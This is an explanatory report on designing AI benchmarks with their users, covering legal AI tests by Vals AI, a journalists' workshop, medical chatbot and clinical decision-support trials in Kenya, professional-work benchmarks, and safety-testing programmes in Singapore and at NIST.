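*LegalBench* (2023), an earlier and more academic project, presents 162 tasks, most of them created by legal professionals, and gives results for 20 models. It sorts the tasks into six types of legal reasoning, such as spotting the legal issues in a set of facts, so that lawyers and developers can discuss results in the same terms. The professionals contributed some tasks because they were useful in practice and others because the skill interested them. The tasks chosen for interest may not matter to any law firm's decisions.

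The mix of tasks is also quite different from the work a lawyer does in a week. According to *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, 118 of the 162 tasks are about interpreting contracts, statutes and other legal language, and only 12 ask for a conclusion from facts and rules. More than half of the tasks come from three collections of questions about contracts. In most tasks, the model chooses a label, such as the type of clause it has been shown. Someone who is good at this may still be bad at drafting a contract, finding the relevant law or working out what a client needs.

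The best models now score almost the same on LegalBench. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* compares 149 models, and on 1 October 2026 the top three were Claude Fable 5 (88.56%), Claude Fable 5.1 (88.51%) and Gemini 4 Argon (88.30%). A law firm would learn more from the prices on the same page, where Gemini 4 Argon costs 40% as much as the other two.

### What the law firms asked for

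Vals AI, a US company that tests AI systems, published its first Vals Legal AI Report in February 2025. More than 80 AI legal assistants were on the market, and only the largest firms could afford to try several side by side. Vals AI asked eight law firms, four of them anonymous, which tasks they wanted tested. The firms then supplied questions, documents, reference answers and lists of the points a correct answer should contain.

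For comparison, an outsourcing company recruited independent lawyers to answer the same questions without generative AI. The lawyers had two weeks and thought the work came from an ordinary client. Some of the documents were hundreds of pages long.

A language model graded each answer by checking whether it contained each expected point. On most tasks, the score is the percentage of these checks that the answers passed. Vals AI also reviewed the failing scores, which could correct answers the model had wrongly failed but wouldn't catch any it had wrongly passed.

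| Task | Questions | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Harvey | Oliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | 30 | 71.1 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 64.0 |
| Answering questions about a document | 30 | 70.1 | 89.6 | 72.7 | 94.8 | 74.0 |
| Summarising documents | 20 | 50.3 | 77.2 | 58.9 | 72.1 | 62.4 |
| Redlining (amending contracts and reviewing changes) | 20 | 79.7 | – | 53.6 | 65.0 | – |
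| Analysing court transcripts | 30 | 53.7 | – | 64.8 | 77.8 | – |
| Writing chronologies | 10 | 80.2 | 78.0 | withdrew | 80.2 | 66.9 |
| Searching US company filings | 100 | 70.1 | – | – | withdrew | 55.2 |

A dash means the vendor didn't enter the product for that task. The report's text gives Harvey 59.4 for redlining, but the lawyers did better either way.

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The report's margins of error are only about one standard error, and they are calculated as if every check were independent, although about a dozen checks may come from a single chronology. Harvey's four-point lead over the lawyers at extracting data could easily be due to chance. Its lead of almost 25 points at answering questions about documents is much less likely to be.

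The lawyers also tended to write short answers, which lowered their scores. When a question asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, they correctly said yes but, unlike all the AI tools, didn't mention that the other side sometimes had time to fix the problem first. A client might well need that detail. But Vals AI notes that the lawyers weren't told the things they would usually know, such as who would read the answer and why, so they had to guess how much to include. Their score of 50.3% for summaries probably reflects this guesswork as well as real omissions. Vals AI accepts that another lawyer or firm might want different facts in a summary.

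The firms' questions didn't always suit the products either. Harvey and Vincent AI both had features designed for redlining, but the firms' redlining questions were too open-ended for them, so Vals AI tested the products' general assistants instead. This matched the task as the firms saw it, but a buyer could underestimate what the products can do when people use them as intended.

### Vendors who can say no

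Vals AI tested products only with their vendors' permission. Vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* reports that they could withdraw even after seeing their results, provided the withdrawal was made public. Harvey withdrew from the task of searching company filings, and vLex, which makes Vincent AI, withdrew from writing chronologies. LexisNexis withdrew from extracting data, answering questions and summarising after Vals AI had written the report, so its product doesn't appear in the results.

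LexisNexis withdrew its results because, it said, a major upgrade had made them "out-of-date and inaccurate", as quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). AI products change quickly, so this may be true, but a vendor with good results would have had less reason to withdraw them, and readers can't tell whether the upgrade or low scores prompted the decision. If low scores are more likely to be withdrawn, the published ones make the market look better than it is. Missing products also make rankings less informative, as when Oliver ranked first among AI tools for searching company filings because it was the only one left.

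Stanford researchers tested legal AI tools without permission in 2024, and Stanford HAI reported that the tools made up information in at least one of every six queries. The vendors couldn't withdraw these results, but Legal IT Insider reports that the researchers had no official licence to test the products and that people in the industry saw the questions as contrived to trick the AI. Vals AI's approach gave it full access and the vendors' help in setting up their products properly. At least one participating vendor was also a Vals AI customer, which Vals AI disclosed.

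Law firms may be able to get the benefits of both approaches, because vendors want their business. A group of firms could write a test and refuse to buy from vendors that withhold their results on it.

### The second edition

Vendor consent mattered even more in Vals AI's separate study of legal research, published in October 2025. Law firms again supplied the questions, but the three largest legal research platforms were missing, so the results couldn't show firms how those platforms compare. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't take part. vLex agreed to, then withdrew because it felt the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise tools, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made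 public.

Vals AI did test three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, along with ChatGPT. Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports that practising lawyers from a US firm answered the same 200 questions. This time, at least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%.

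The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. Every product scored higher than the lawyers on all three criteria, so no other choice of weights would have put the lawyers ahead. The weights mattered more for the comparison between the AI products. ChatGPT was as accurate as the average legal product, at 80%, but scored six points lower on its sources. Sources made up 40% of the overall score, so this lowered ChatGPT's overall score by 2.4 points.

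As with the rubrics for medical advice, the total score can hide a serious mistake. An answer that is wrong in substance can still get half marks if it is clearly written and cites the right sources, which also make it look reliable.

Two of the published examples show what the scores reward:

- One question asked about a buyer's rights in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers understood that this was about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because they took it as a question about real estate or missed the right provisions.
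- Another asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations. The AI products explained the exceptions in detail and scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers scored 18%, with a short answer that left out most of the exceptions and relied on a weak case.

A trade association would need to know about those exceptions, so the lawyers' low score reflected more than style. But the test didn't allow follow-up questions, which a client could have used to get the missing details. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

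### A workshop with journalists

In *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) began by asking journalists what a test should measure. They invited 23 people with experience of generative AI in news to a day-long workshop in the United States. Most were reporters, editors, engineers or managers at news organisations, but five were academics. Only one person came from local media.

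Before the workshop, the participants rated how important it was to test various newsroom tasks and journalistic values. The researchers used these ratings and earlier studies to choose six tasks, including summarising and fact-checking, and six values, including accuracy, transparency and timeliness. Each participant joined two 90-minute discussions in groups of three or four. Those discussing a task described how they used AI for it and how they would judge the results. Those discussing a value described how an AI system might violate it and how to test for this. The researchers took notes instead of recording the discussions, so that people could speak freely despite their employers' disclosure rules.

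The participants rarely used existing benchmarks to choose a model for a task. They mostly tried models on the story they were working on, changed the prompt and judged the answers by instinct. Teams that build products on language models do similar "vibe checks". The group was small and unusually experienced with AI, so the workshop can't show how common this is among journalists, but it does suggest that familiarity with AI doesn't make people rely on benchmarks.

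Turning these instincts into a shared test was difficult, for four main reasons:

- The right criteria depended on the use. A summary for readers should be engaging and the right length, but a reporter using one for research cares more about bias and where each claim comes from.
- Journalistic values can conflict. Publishing quickly leaves less time for checking, and some participants worried that disclosing the use of AI could damage the business.
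- Participants weren't sure who should decide what a good answer is. Editors, lawyers and the audience could all have a claim, and different newsrooms have different styles.
- Good test data takes time and staff, which newsrooms lack. Many participants also feared that AI companies would train on any test data they published, which would make the scores meaningless.

Some participants still wanted a standard benchmark for the whole industry, which could help them pressure developers and decide whether to adopt a new model. Many others preferred a "cookbook" of methods that each newsroom could adapt.

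### A cookbook with three recipes

Li and colleagues built a prototype of the cookbook. It consists of three computational notebooks, documents that combine explanations with code that the reader can run and change. Each is based on a published investigation:

1. one on how US federal agencies responded to requests for information about their use of AI
2. one on banned goods for sale on Amazon
3. one on reports of unwanted sexual behaviour on apps in Apple's app store

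All three test how well a model extracts information from the documents behind the story. Each notebook explains the task and the data, runs a prompt on the models a journalist chooses, and compares the results with what the reporters had found. One notebook also uses cases that the reporters had marked "unsure" to test how models handle uncertainty. A journalist can keep the structure and replace the data, prompt or scoring.

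The researchers chose these examples largely because the data was public. They had asked workshop participants for internal material, for example to test summaries. Some were willing to share it for research, but no organisation agreed to release it for a public benchmark. The prototype therefore covers only one of the six tasks from the workshop. Two of the three investigations date from 2019 and 2020, so the published stories may be in a model's training data. Data like this also usually appears only after publication, so it is of limited help to a reporter who needs to test a model while working on a story.

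Law firms had a similar problem. Vals AI wanted them to supply past work, but client confidentiality and other ethical duties generally prevented this, so they had to write new answers. This limited the number of long transcripts and chronologies in the test. Vals AI also dropped a planned task on e-discovery, the search through electronic documents for evidence in a case, because it couldn't get enough data. Firms might most want AI's help with large collections of private documents, so confidentiality can keep some of the most useful tasks out of a public test.

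The cookbook offers a partial solution, since newsrooms can share the method without sharing their data. Law firms could do the same. But outsiders can't check the answers, and scores from different organisations aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues also haven't yet studied newsrooms using the cookbook, so it is too early to say whether it works in practice.

### Who should write the criteria, and when?

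In the Vals tests, law firms alone decided what a good answer should contain. Szymanski and colleagues compared criteria written by experts, ordinary users and language models. The experts were five dietitians and five maths teachers, and the users were ten people who had used such services. Each person considered three requests for help with either nutrition or maths, such as advice on a breakfast cereal or a hint for an algebra problem, while five language models considered the requests in both fields. All of them wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised them after seeing three AI-generated answers.

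The examples below come from the cereal request, and the last column gives the researchers' advice on when to involve each group:

| | Example of a criterion | When to involve them |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and protein | Before they see any answers, and again afterwards if there is enough money |
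| Lay users | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | After they see answers, as part of testing how easy the system is to use |
| Language models | Assess the added sugars and their possible effects | Before they see any answers, for basic checks and clearer wording |

The criteria sometimes contradicted each other. For one algebra problem, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first hint so that the student could try the next step, while a language model's criterion required a breakdown of the remaining steps. A grader using the model's criterion would have rewarded the answer the teacher thought was worse.

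The three groups' criteria became more alike after the groups saw the answers, because all three started to ask for things the answers already contained. People also noticed what was missing or wrong. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. The language models mostly described what was in the answers, so relying on them at this stage could turn one answer's mistakes into the standard for judging the next.

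This is a good reason to have experts write some criteria first. They can revise the list later, so this doesn't conflict much with the earlier finding that people discover new criteria as they grade. Law firms that write reference answers before seeing a product's output already do the first part.

The case for bringing in lay users only afterwards is weaker. Some lay users wanted food recommendations to fit their budget, which affects what makes a recommendation good as well as how to present it. A legal client might similarly care about the cost of following the advice. If experts have already settled the main criteria, it may be too late to add cost.

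The study was small. It used models from 2024 with simple instructions, so newer models might write better criteria. Szymanski and colleagues haven't tested the staged process in practice or shown that criteria from any of the groups lead to more reliable scores.

### What about the client?

Clients had no formal role in either Vals study, although Vals AI hopes to involve companies' in-house legal teams. The law firms' criteria probably overlap with what clients want, since both need answers that get the law right. But a firm may prefer a longer answer because it protects the firm if something goes wrong, while the client would rather have a clear recommendation. The scores can't show whether following the firm's preference helps the client.

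In the first Vals report, the AI tools were between six and 80 times faster than the lawyers. Clients may get a lower bill or a quicker decision as a result, depending on what the firm charges and how long its lawyers spend checking the AI's work. Vals AI tested each task in isolation and acknowledges that a tool's value to customers also depends on how it fits into the rest of their work.

A more recent test evaluated 23 models as a first source of help with civil legal problems for people who may not have a lawyer. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures ran the test, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). The models were worse at directing people to local services than at explaining the law, meeting only 30% to 50% of the criteria for local referrals. Someone facing eviction may need the number of a free legal clinic more than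 a good explanation of housing law, but a large law firm would have little reason to test its own tools for this. The criteria still apply only to the model's answer, so a model could meet all of them by recommending a clinic that has no appointments left.

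## Do tests designed with users predict results in use?

A panel of nurses can confirm that a test's questions resemble the messages their clinic receives and that its grading criteria are sensible. But they can't tell from reading the test whether a tool that scores higher will do more good in the clinic. That depends on the test's predictive validity, which is how well its scores predict results in use. The only way to measure this is to compare tools' scores with what happens when people use the tools.

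Nurses can approve a test that doesn't predict how well a tool will work in their clinics. Suppose four tools for spotting urgent messages score between 94% and 97%, and the clinics that buy them differ mainly in how quickly a nurse reads the alerts. The clinics' results will then depend mainly on staffing and be almost unrelated to the scores, even if the test questions were realistic. Schwartz and Waters add that experts who label an AI system's answers as acceptable do so away from real working conditions, so their labels may not predict outcomes either.

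Researchers rarely check whether tests designed with users predict results in use. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a 2026 study of 56 benchmarks and 53 models, reports that few benchmarks, if any, have been through the earlier step of establishing construct validity, which means showing that they measure what they are said to measure. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which examines tests of common sense, points out that correcting a benchmark's questions and answers doesn't show that its scores relate to anything outside it. It also raises the question of whether a specialised score adds anything to a general measure of ability. A stronger model tends to do better at most things, so a test written with clinicians might predict results in a hospital no better than an ordinary exam would.

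### What patients leave out

A model's test results can greatly overstate how well people do when they use it. An Oxford-led randomised study by Bean and colleagues, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, compared the two. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study had 1,298 participants from the general public. The language models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

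*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop largely to people giving the models incomplete or misleading information. The two percentages show how much performance dropped when people used the models, but not whether people did better with a model than without one.

The study first appeared in 2025, and its models are now well behind the best. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026, but Hua and colleagues tested part of the problem in July 2026. They wrote four cases that each begin with a vague message. In one, the message is "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and the person later turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection. They gave the cases to a current ChatGPT model, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

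In nine of the 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the models began by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines. When the models were told to ask questions first, none gave early advice in any of the 12 conversations, but only one asked about illness or medicines in its first reply to the vomiting patient. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the models usually corrected a dangerous plan once the patient mentioned it. But a test that starts with a complete description of the patient can't detect whether a model fails to ask for the information it needs.

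A much larger study by Breda and colleagues provides evidence that it matters whether a chatbot asks users questions. Between June 2025 and April 2026, they randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version, which showed how Gemini 2.0 Flash performed without special guidance, let users lead the conversation, while the other four interviewed them about their symptoms. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average, where a result counted as accurate if the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included one the user reported getting from a clinician. But the study measured the chatbot's diagnoses, whereas users in Bean and colleagues' study had to reach their own answer.

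Trials with people are expensive, so many evaluators have a language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and many gave more favourable ratings. If missing information was the main problem for Bean and colleagues' participants, a test with simulated users would hide it. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also warns that simulated users can make chatbots look better than they are.

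*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more positive, concluding that simulated users based on varied profiles of people can be an effective, cheap substitute. Both views could be right for different purposes, because an overly cooperative simulated user might still rank chatbots correctly while overstating how well each would work with real people.

### Good advice that doctors don't use

The gap between a model's performance and its user's remains even when the user is a doctor. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and didn't outperform GPT-4 alone.

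Wu and colleagues found much the same with the newer GPT-5.4. Many doctors left its good suggestions out of their plans. When doctors used the model, they averaged fewer than two exchanges with it. If they had adopted the suggestions they left out, the combined plans would have been better than either the doctors' or the model's.

Doctors can also follow a model too readily. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the doctors were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34% otherwise. But a supporting citation reduced how often they resisted incorrect advice, from 92% to 35%.

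The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. Even so, the finding complicates tests that reward citations, such as Vals AI's study of legal research, because better sources could raise a tool's score while making its remaining errors harder for users to reject.

### Fitting a tool to Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, an assistant that checks clinicians' notes for possible mistakes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The first version gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and rated 85 of the responses good or outstanding and none harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The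 audit fairly tested the advice but couldn't predict whether clinicians would act on it.

Penda redesigned the tool with its clinicians:

- It now runs automatically when a clinician moves on from an important part of the patient's record. Penda had first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them.
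- A red alert interrupts the clinician, while a yellow one is optional. Early versions gave too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold.
- A green tick shows that there are no concerns. Without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.
- Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool was too slow. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

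For the study, Penda randomly gave half its clinicians in each clinic access to the new version, which used GPT-4o. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. GPT-4.1 also rated the notes. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with AI Consult:

| Type of error | Physicians' ratings, first month | Physicians' ratings, after first month | GPT-4.1's ratings, after first month |
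|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% | 47% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 19% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 22% |

In the first month, the differences in diagnosis and treatment could have been due to chance. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. It had also been fixing technical problems, so coaching may not explain all of the later improvement. GPT-4o was the default model throughout, so a test of the model alone would have missed whatever caused the change. Automatic grading also calls for caution, because the table shows a much larger reduction in treatment errors when GPT-4.1 did the grading than when physicians did.

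Penda's main measure of success was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response in any category was still a red alert. The tool also ran silently for clinicians without access, which gave Penda a baseline. The rate began at 35% to 40% in both groups, then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

Korom and colleagues checked whether the colours matched the physicians' ratings. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits left in red for diagnosis, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. The colours also matched errors in history-taking and treatment, but not in ordering tests, where the error rate was about 30% for every colour. A hospital could check its own measures against physicians' ratings in the same way before relying on them.

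The evidence about patients is weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyze the data, and several authors worked for Penda, so a later trial with an outside team was valuable.

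### Better notes, but healthier patients?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Outside researchers led the trial, though some Penda staff were co-authors. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, in a version nearly identical to the earlier one and still using GPT-4o.

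Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were more than 70% higher with the tool. But treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because patients were unevenly distributed. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. Michigan Public (2026) reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

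The trial therefore can't show whether better notes led to healthier patients. Treatment failures were so rare that, according to one of its authors, detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, more than 14 times as many as it enrolled. The farmers' trial in Telangana similarly found clearer effects on decisions than on welfare.

Clinicians' partial use of the tool may also have limited its benefit. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% of them and ignored 23%. Unlike in the earlier study, there were no extra incentives to use the tool.

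Answers on tests such as HealthBench are further removed from patient care than a clinician's notes are. If a trial with thousands of patients can't establish that better notes improve health, a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that a tool will improve it.

### A sepsis alert that failed elsewhere

Developers' own test results can mislead even when a system predicts a medical event directly. Epic, which sells electronic health-record systems, developed a model to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals were already using the model when a 2021 external validation by Wong and colleagues found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases, despite strong results in internal tests (cited in Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026, *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*).

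A hospital could catch more cases by lowering the alert threshold, though this would also produce more false alarms. But it would first have to know how the model performed on its own patients. The episode shows why a deployer needs results from a source other than the developer, but it doesn't test whether involving users would have helped, and the Epic model isn't a language model.

Mondal and Bhardwaj include it among 28 cases from several fields in which benchmark results did not match usefulness. They collected the cases to illustrate the problem, so the list can't show how often good scores lead to good results.

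### Two tests based on real work

Outside medicine, two benchmarks from 2025 test AI on professional work, with the aim of getting closer to actual use. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly bought past projects from freelancers, along with the instructions and the finished work. For GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their jobs.

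| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 240 projects, including design, architecture and video | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations |
| Average time for a professional | 28.9 hours | 7 hours |
| What counts as success | Evaluators judge that the work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it | Experts in the occupation prefer the AI's work to a professional's, or call it a tie, without being told which is which |
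| Best result in the original paper (October 2025) | 2.5% | 47.6%, on a subset of 220 tasks |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both used real professional work, but a company would have drawn opposite conclusions from their first results. The best model came close to matching professionals on GDPval, while almost every project on the Remote Labor Index failed. This is probably because the Remote Labor Index's projects were longer, involved different kinds of work and were judged by different standards. An employer therefore can't tell what a score means for its own work just from knowing that professionals were involved in the test.

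Both benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require interacting with people, physical work, or waiting to evaluate the results. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge, and gives the model all the context at the start. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. A real client may forget to mention something important, much as participants did in Bean and colleagues' study.

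Neither test includes a judgment from the person who will use the work. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators decide what a "reasonable client" would accept, so they again rely on an imagined user. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. But when only 2.5% of projects succeed, two people who each passed that share at random would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators would agree if more of the work were good.

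Much more of the models' work is good enough now. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose a company tries the model first and hires a freelancer whenever the result isn't good enough. On a typical $200 project, it would save about $83 on average, before the cost of running the model and checking its work. With a score of 2.5%, it would have saved only $5.

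The new score could therefore change the company's decision, but only if the company's projects resemble those in the index and its staff can recognise bad work. The company could check both conditions on a few past projects, including some where the client's instructions were incomplete.

### Which test leads to better choices?

None of these studies had some deployers choose a tool using a co-designed test and others using a standard one, and then compared the results. The Penda studies come closest to showing the value of working with users, but Penda's clinicians helped design the tool, not a benchmark for choosing between tools. The 2025 study also compared clinicians with the tool to clinicians without it, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from having clinicians help design it.

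Researchers could compare the two kinds of test directly by giving many hospitals the same shortlist of tools. Half the hospitals, chosen at random, would see the tools' scores on a test designed with clinicians, and the rest would see scores on a standard exam. They would then compare how well the chosen tools worked. If both tests led hospitals to choose the same tool, the co-designed test would have added nothing to the decision, however much the clinicians preferred it.

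A cheaper study could score tools that hospitals already use on both tests and check which test's scores better match the errors staff make with each tool. Hospitals differ in their patients and staffing, so each tool would need to be in use at several sites. With only five tools, correctly picking the best one would be weak evidence for a test, because a test with no predictive validity would still do so one time in five.

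## Can deployers help design AI safety tests?

Deployers can help a good deal with safety tests when a hospital or bank is deciding whether one application is safe in its own setting, but much less when a developer or government is deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. A hospital knows its patients, its staff and the consequences of a mistake, but it has no special knowledge of whether the same model could break into a power company's network.

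### Pairing deployers with testers

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot matched 17 deployers of generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The deployers came from ten industries, including finance, healthcare and human resources, according to TechNode Global.

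AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons why testing the underlying model isn't enough. The first is context, since a made-up answer that an office helpdesk could tolerate may be unacceptable in a clinic. The second is complexity, since an application connects the model to existing data, processes and software, any of which can fail. The pilot therefore required testers to examine the whole application, which had to be in use or intended for launch. Each tester also had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

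Choosing the risks and tests took a lot of judgement. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that the organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. This is a good reason to involve deployers, because a testing firm may know how to make a chatbot leak data without knowing which leaks would do the most damage. Relying on experts also makes such tests expensive to repeat.

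The pilot was meant to inform future standards, build a market for outside testing and improve testing software. It wasn't designed to check whether the tests predicted failures in use, so its results can't show that the pairs chose the right risks.

The work has continued in two forms. One is a Starter Kit of voluntary guidelines, which at first covered four risks: hallucination (made-up information), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to deliberate attack (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*). A small company can start with these, but a clinic would have to add missed emergencies, which don't fit neatly under any of the four. The other is the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), which has matched deployers with testers since July 2025.

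### TV spoilers and nut allergies

By contrast, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the tasks itself for its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) and invited organisations to submit AI applications. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot with seven applications from five organisations in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

The three tasks were discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal and planning a trip. Each stood in for a more serious risk. Plot spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information that an application should withhold. NIST tested the applications in three ways:

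- In model testing, the application answered a fixed set of prompts.
- In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules.
- In field testing, people used it as they might in ordinary life, then filled in a questionnaire.

Annotators also labelled the conversations. NIST (2025) gives these example risk scores, where 10 is the worst possible:

| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
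| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each column covers a different application and task, so scores are comparable only within a column. Field testing made the trip planner and the TV guide look riskier than the fixed prompts had, but it made the meal planner look safer. The meal planner's fixed prompts were demanding. They included requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with nut allergies, for a coeliac patient, and for someone who wanted them "the more raw, the better". Field testers probably made easier requests.

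In all three examples, the overall score is the worst of the three results. A food company with many allergic customers might want that much caution, while another company might care more about the field test.

Field testers' answers gave the TV guide a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers, but 5 for being unhelpful and 5 for being incomplete. A count of leaks would have missed these problems, because an application can avoid leaks by telling people very little. Even trained annotators found some rules hard to apply. Before calibration, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules.

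The pilot didn't test whether a chatbot that protects plot twists also protects account details, which a bank would still need to know. Future versions of ARIA will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk, although NIST doesn't intend it as a certification scheme, according to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Deployers could help with these adjustments because they know more than NIST about their customers and the harm an error would do. In August 2026, NIST (2026) also asked business decision-makers and other readers of evaluation reports to comment on a separate draft framework.

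### One model, two clinics

ARIA's mixed results fit a broader argument about alignment, which is roughly how well an AI system does what people want it to do. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine asking two clinical tools built on the same model about a drug interaction. One tool passes the question straight to the model and shows its first reply. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the model alone could reveal this difference, because both tools use the same model.

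Vishwarupe and colleagues write the behaviour of a deployed system, *B*, as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*). It depends on the model, *M*; on what developers build around the model, *S*, such as its instructions, memory and tools; and on the context, *C*, including who uses the system and who supervises it. Knowing *M* is enough to predict *B* only if *S* and *C* are fixed or don't matter. They therefore want anyone making a claim about alignment to say which level the evidence comes from: the model's training, its single responses, its conversations with users, or its deployment in an organisation.

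They also had two coders check what 16 benchmarks measure. None of the benchmarks scored whether a system helps users check its answers, and only one gave partial credit for letting users steer how it works. These were mostly well-known general benchmarks, and tests designed with professionals may do a little better. For example, Vals AI graded the sources in its legal research study.

An experiment with 180 transcripts then tested three models in four setups. Instructions to help the user check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for this quality from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. A deployer therefore can't assume that a fix for one model will work on another. The coders scored only the transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show whether users caught more mistakes. There is reason for caution, because in the earlier study a supporting citation made doctors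 less likely to resist wrong advice.

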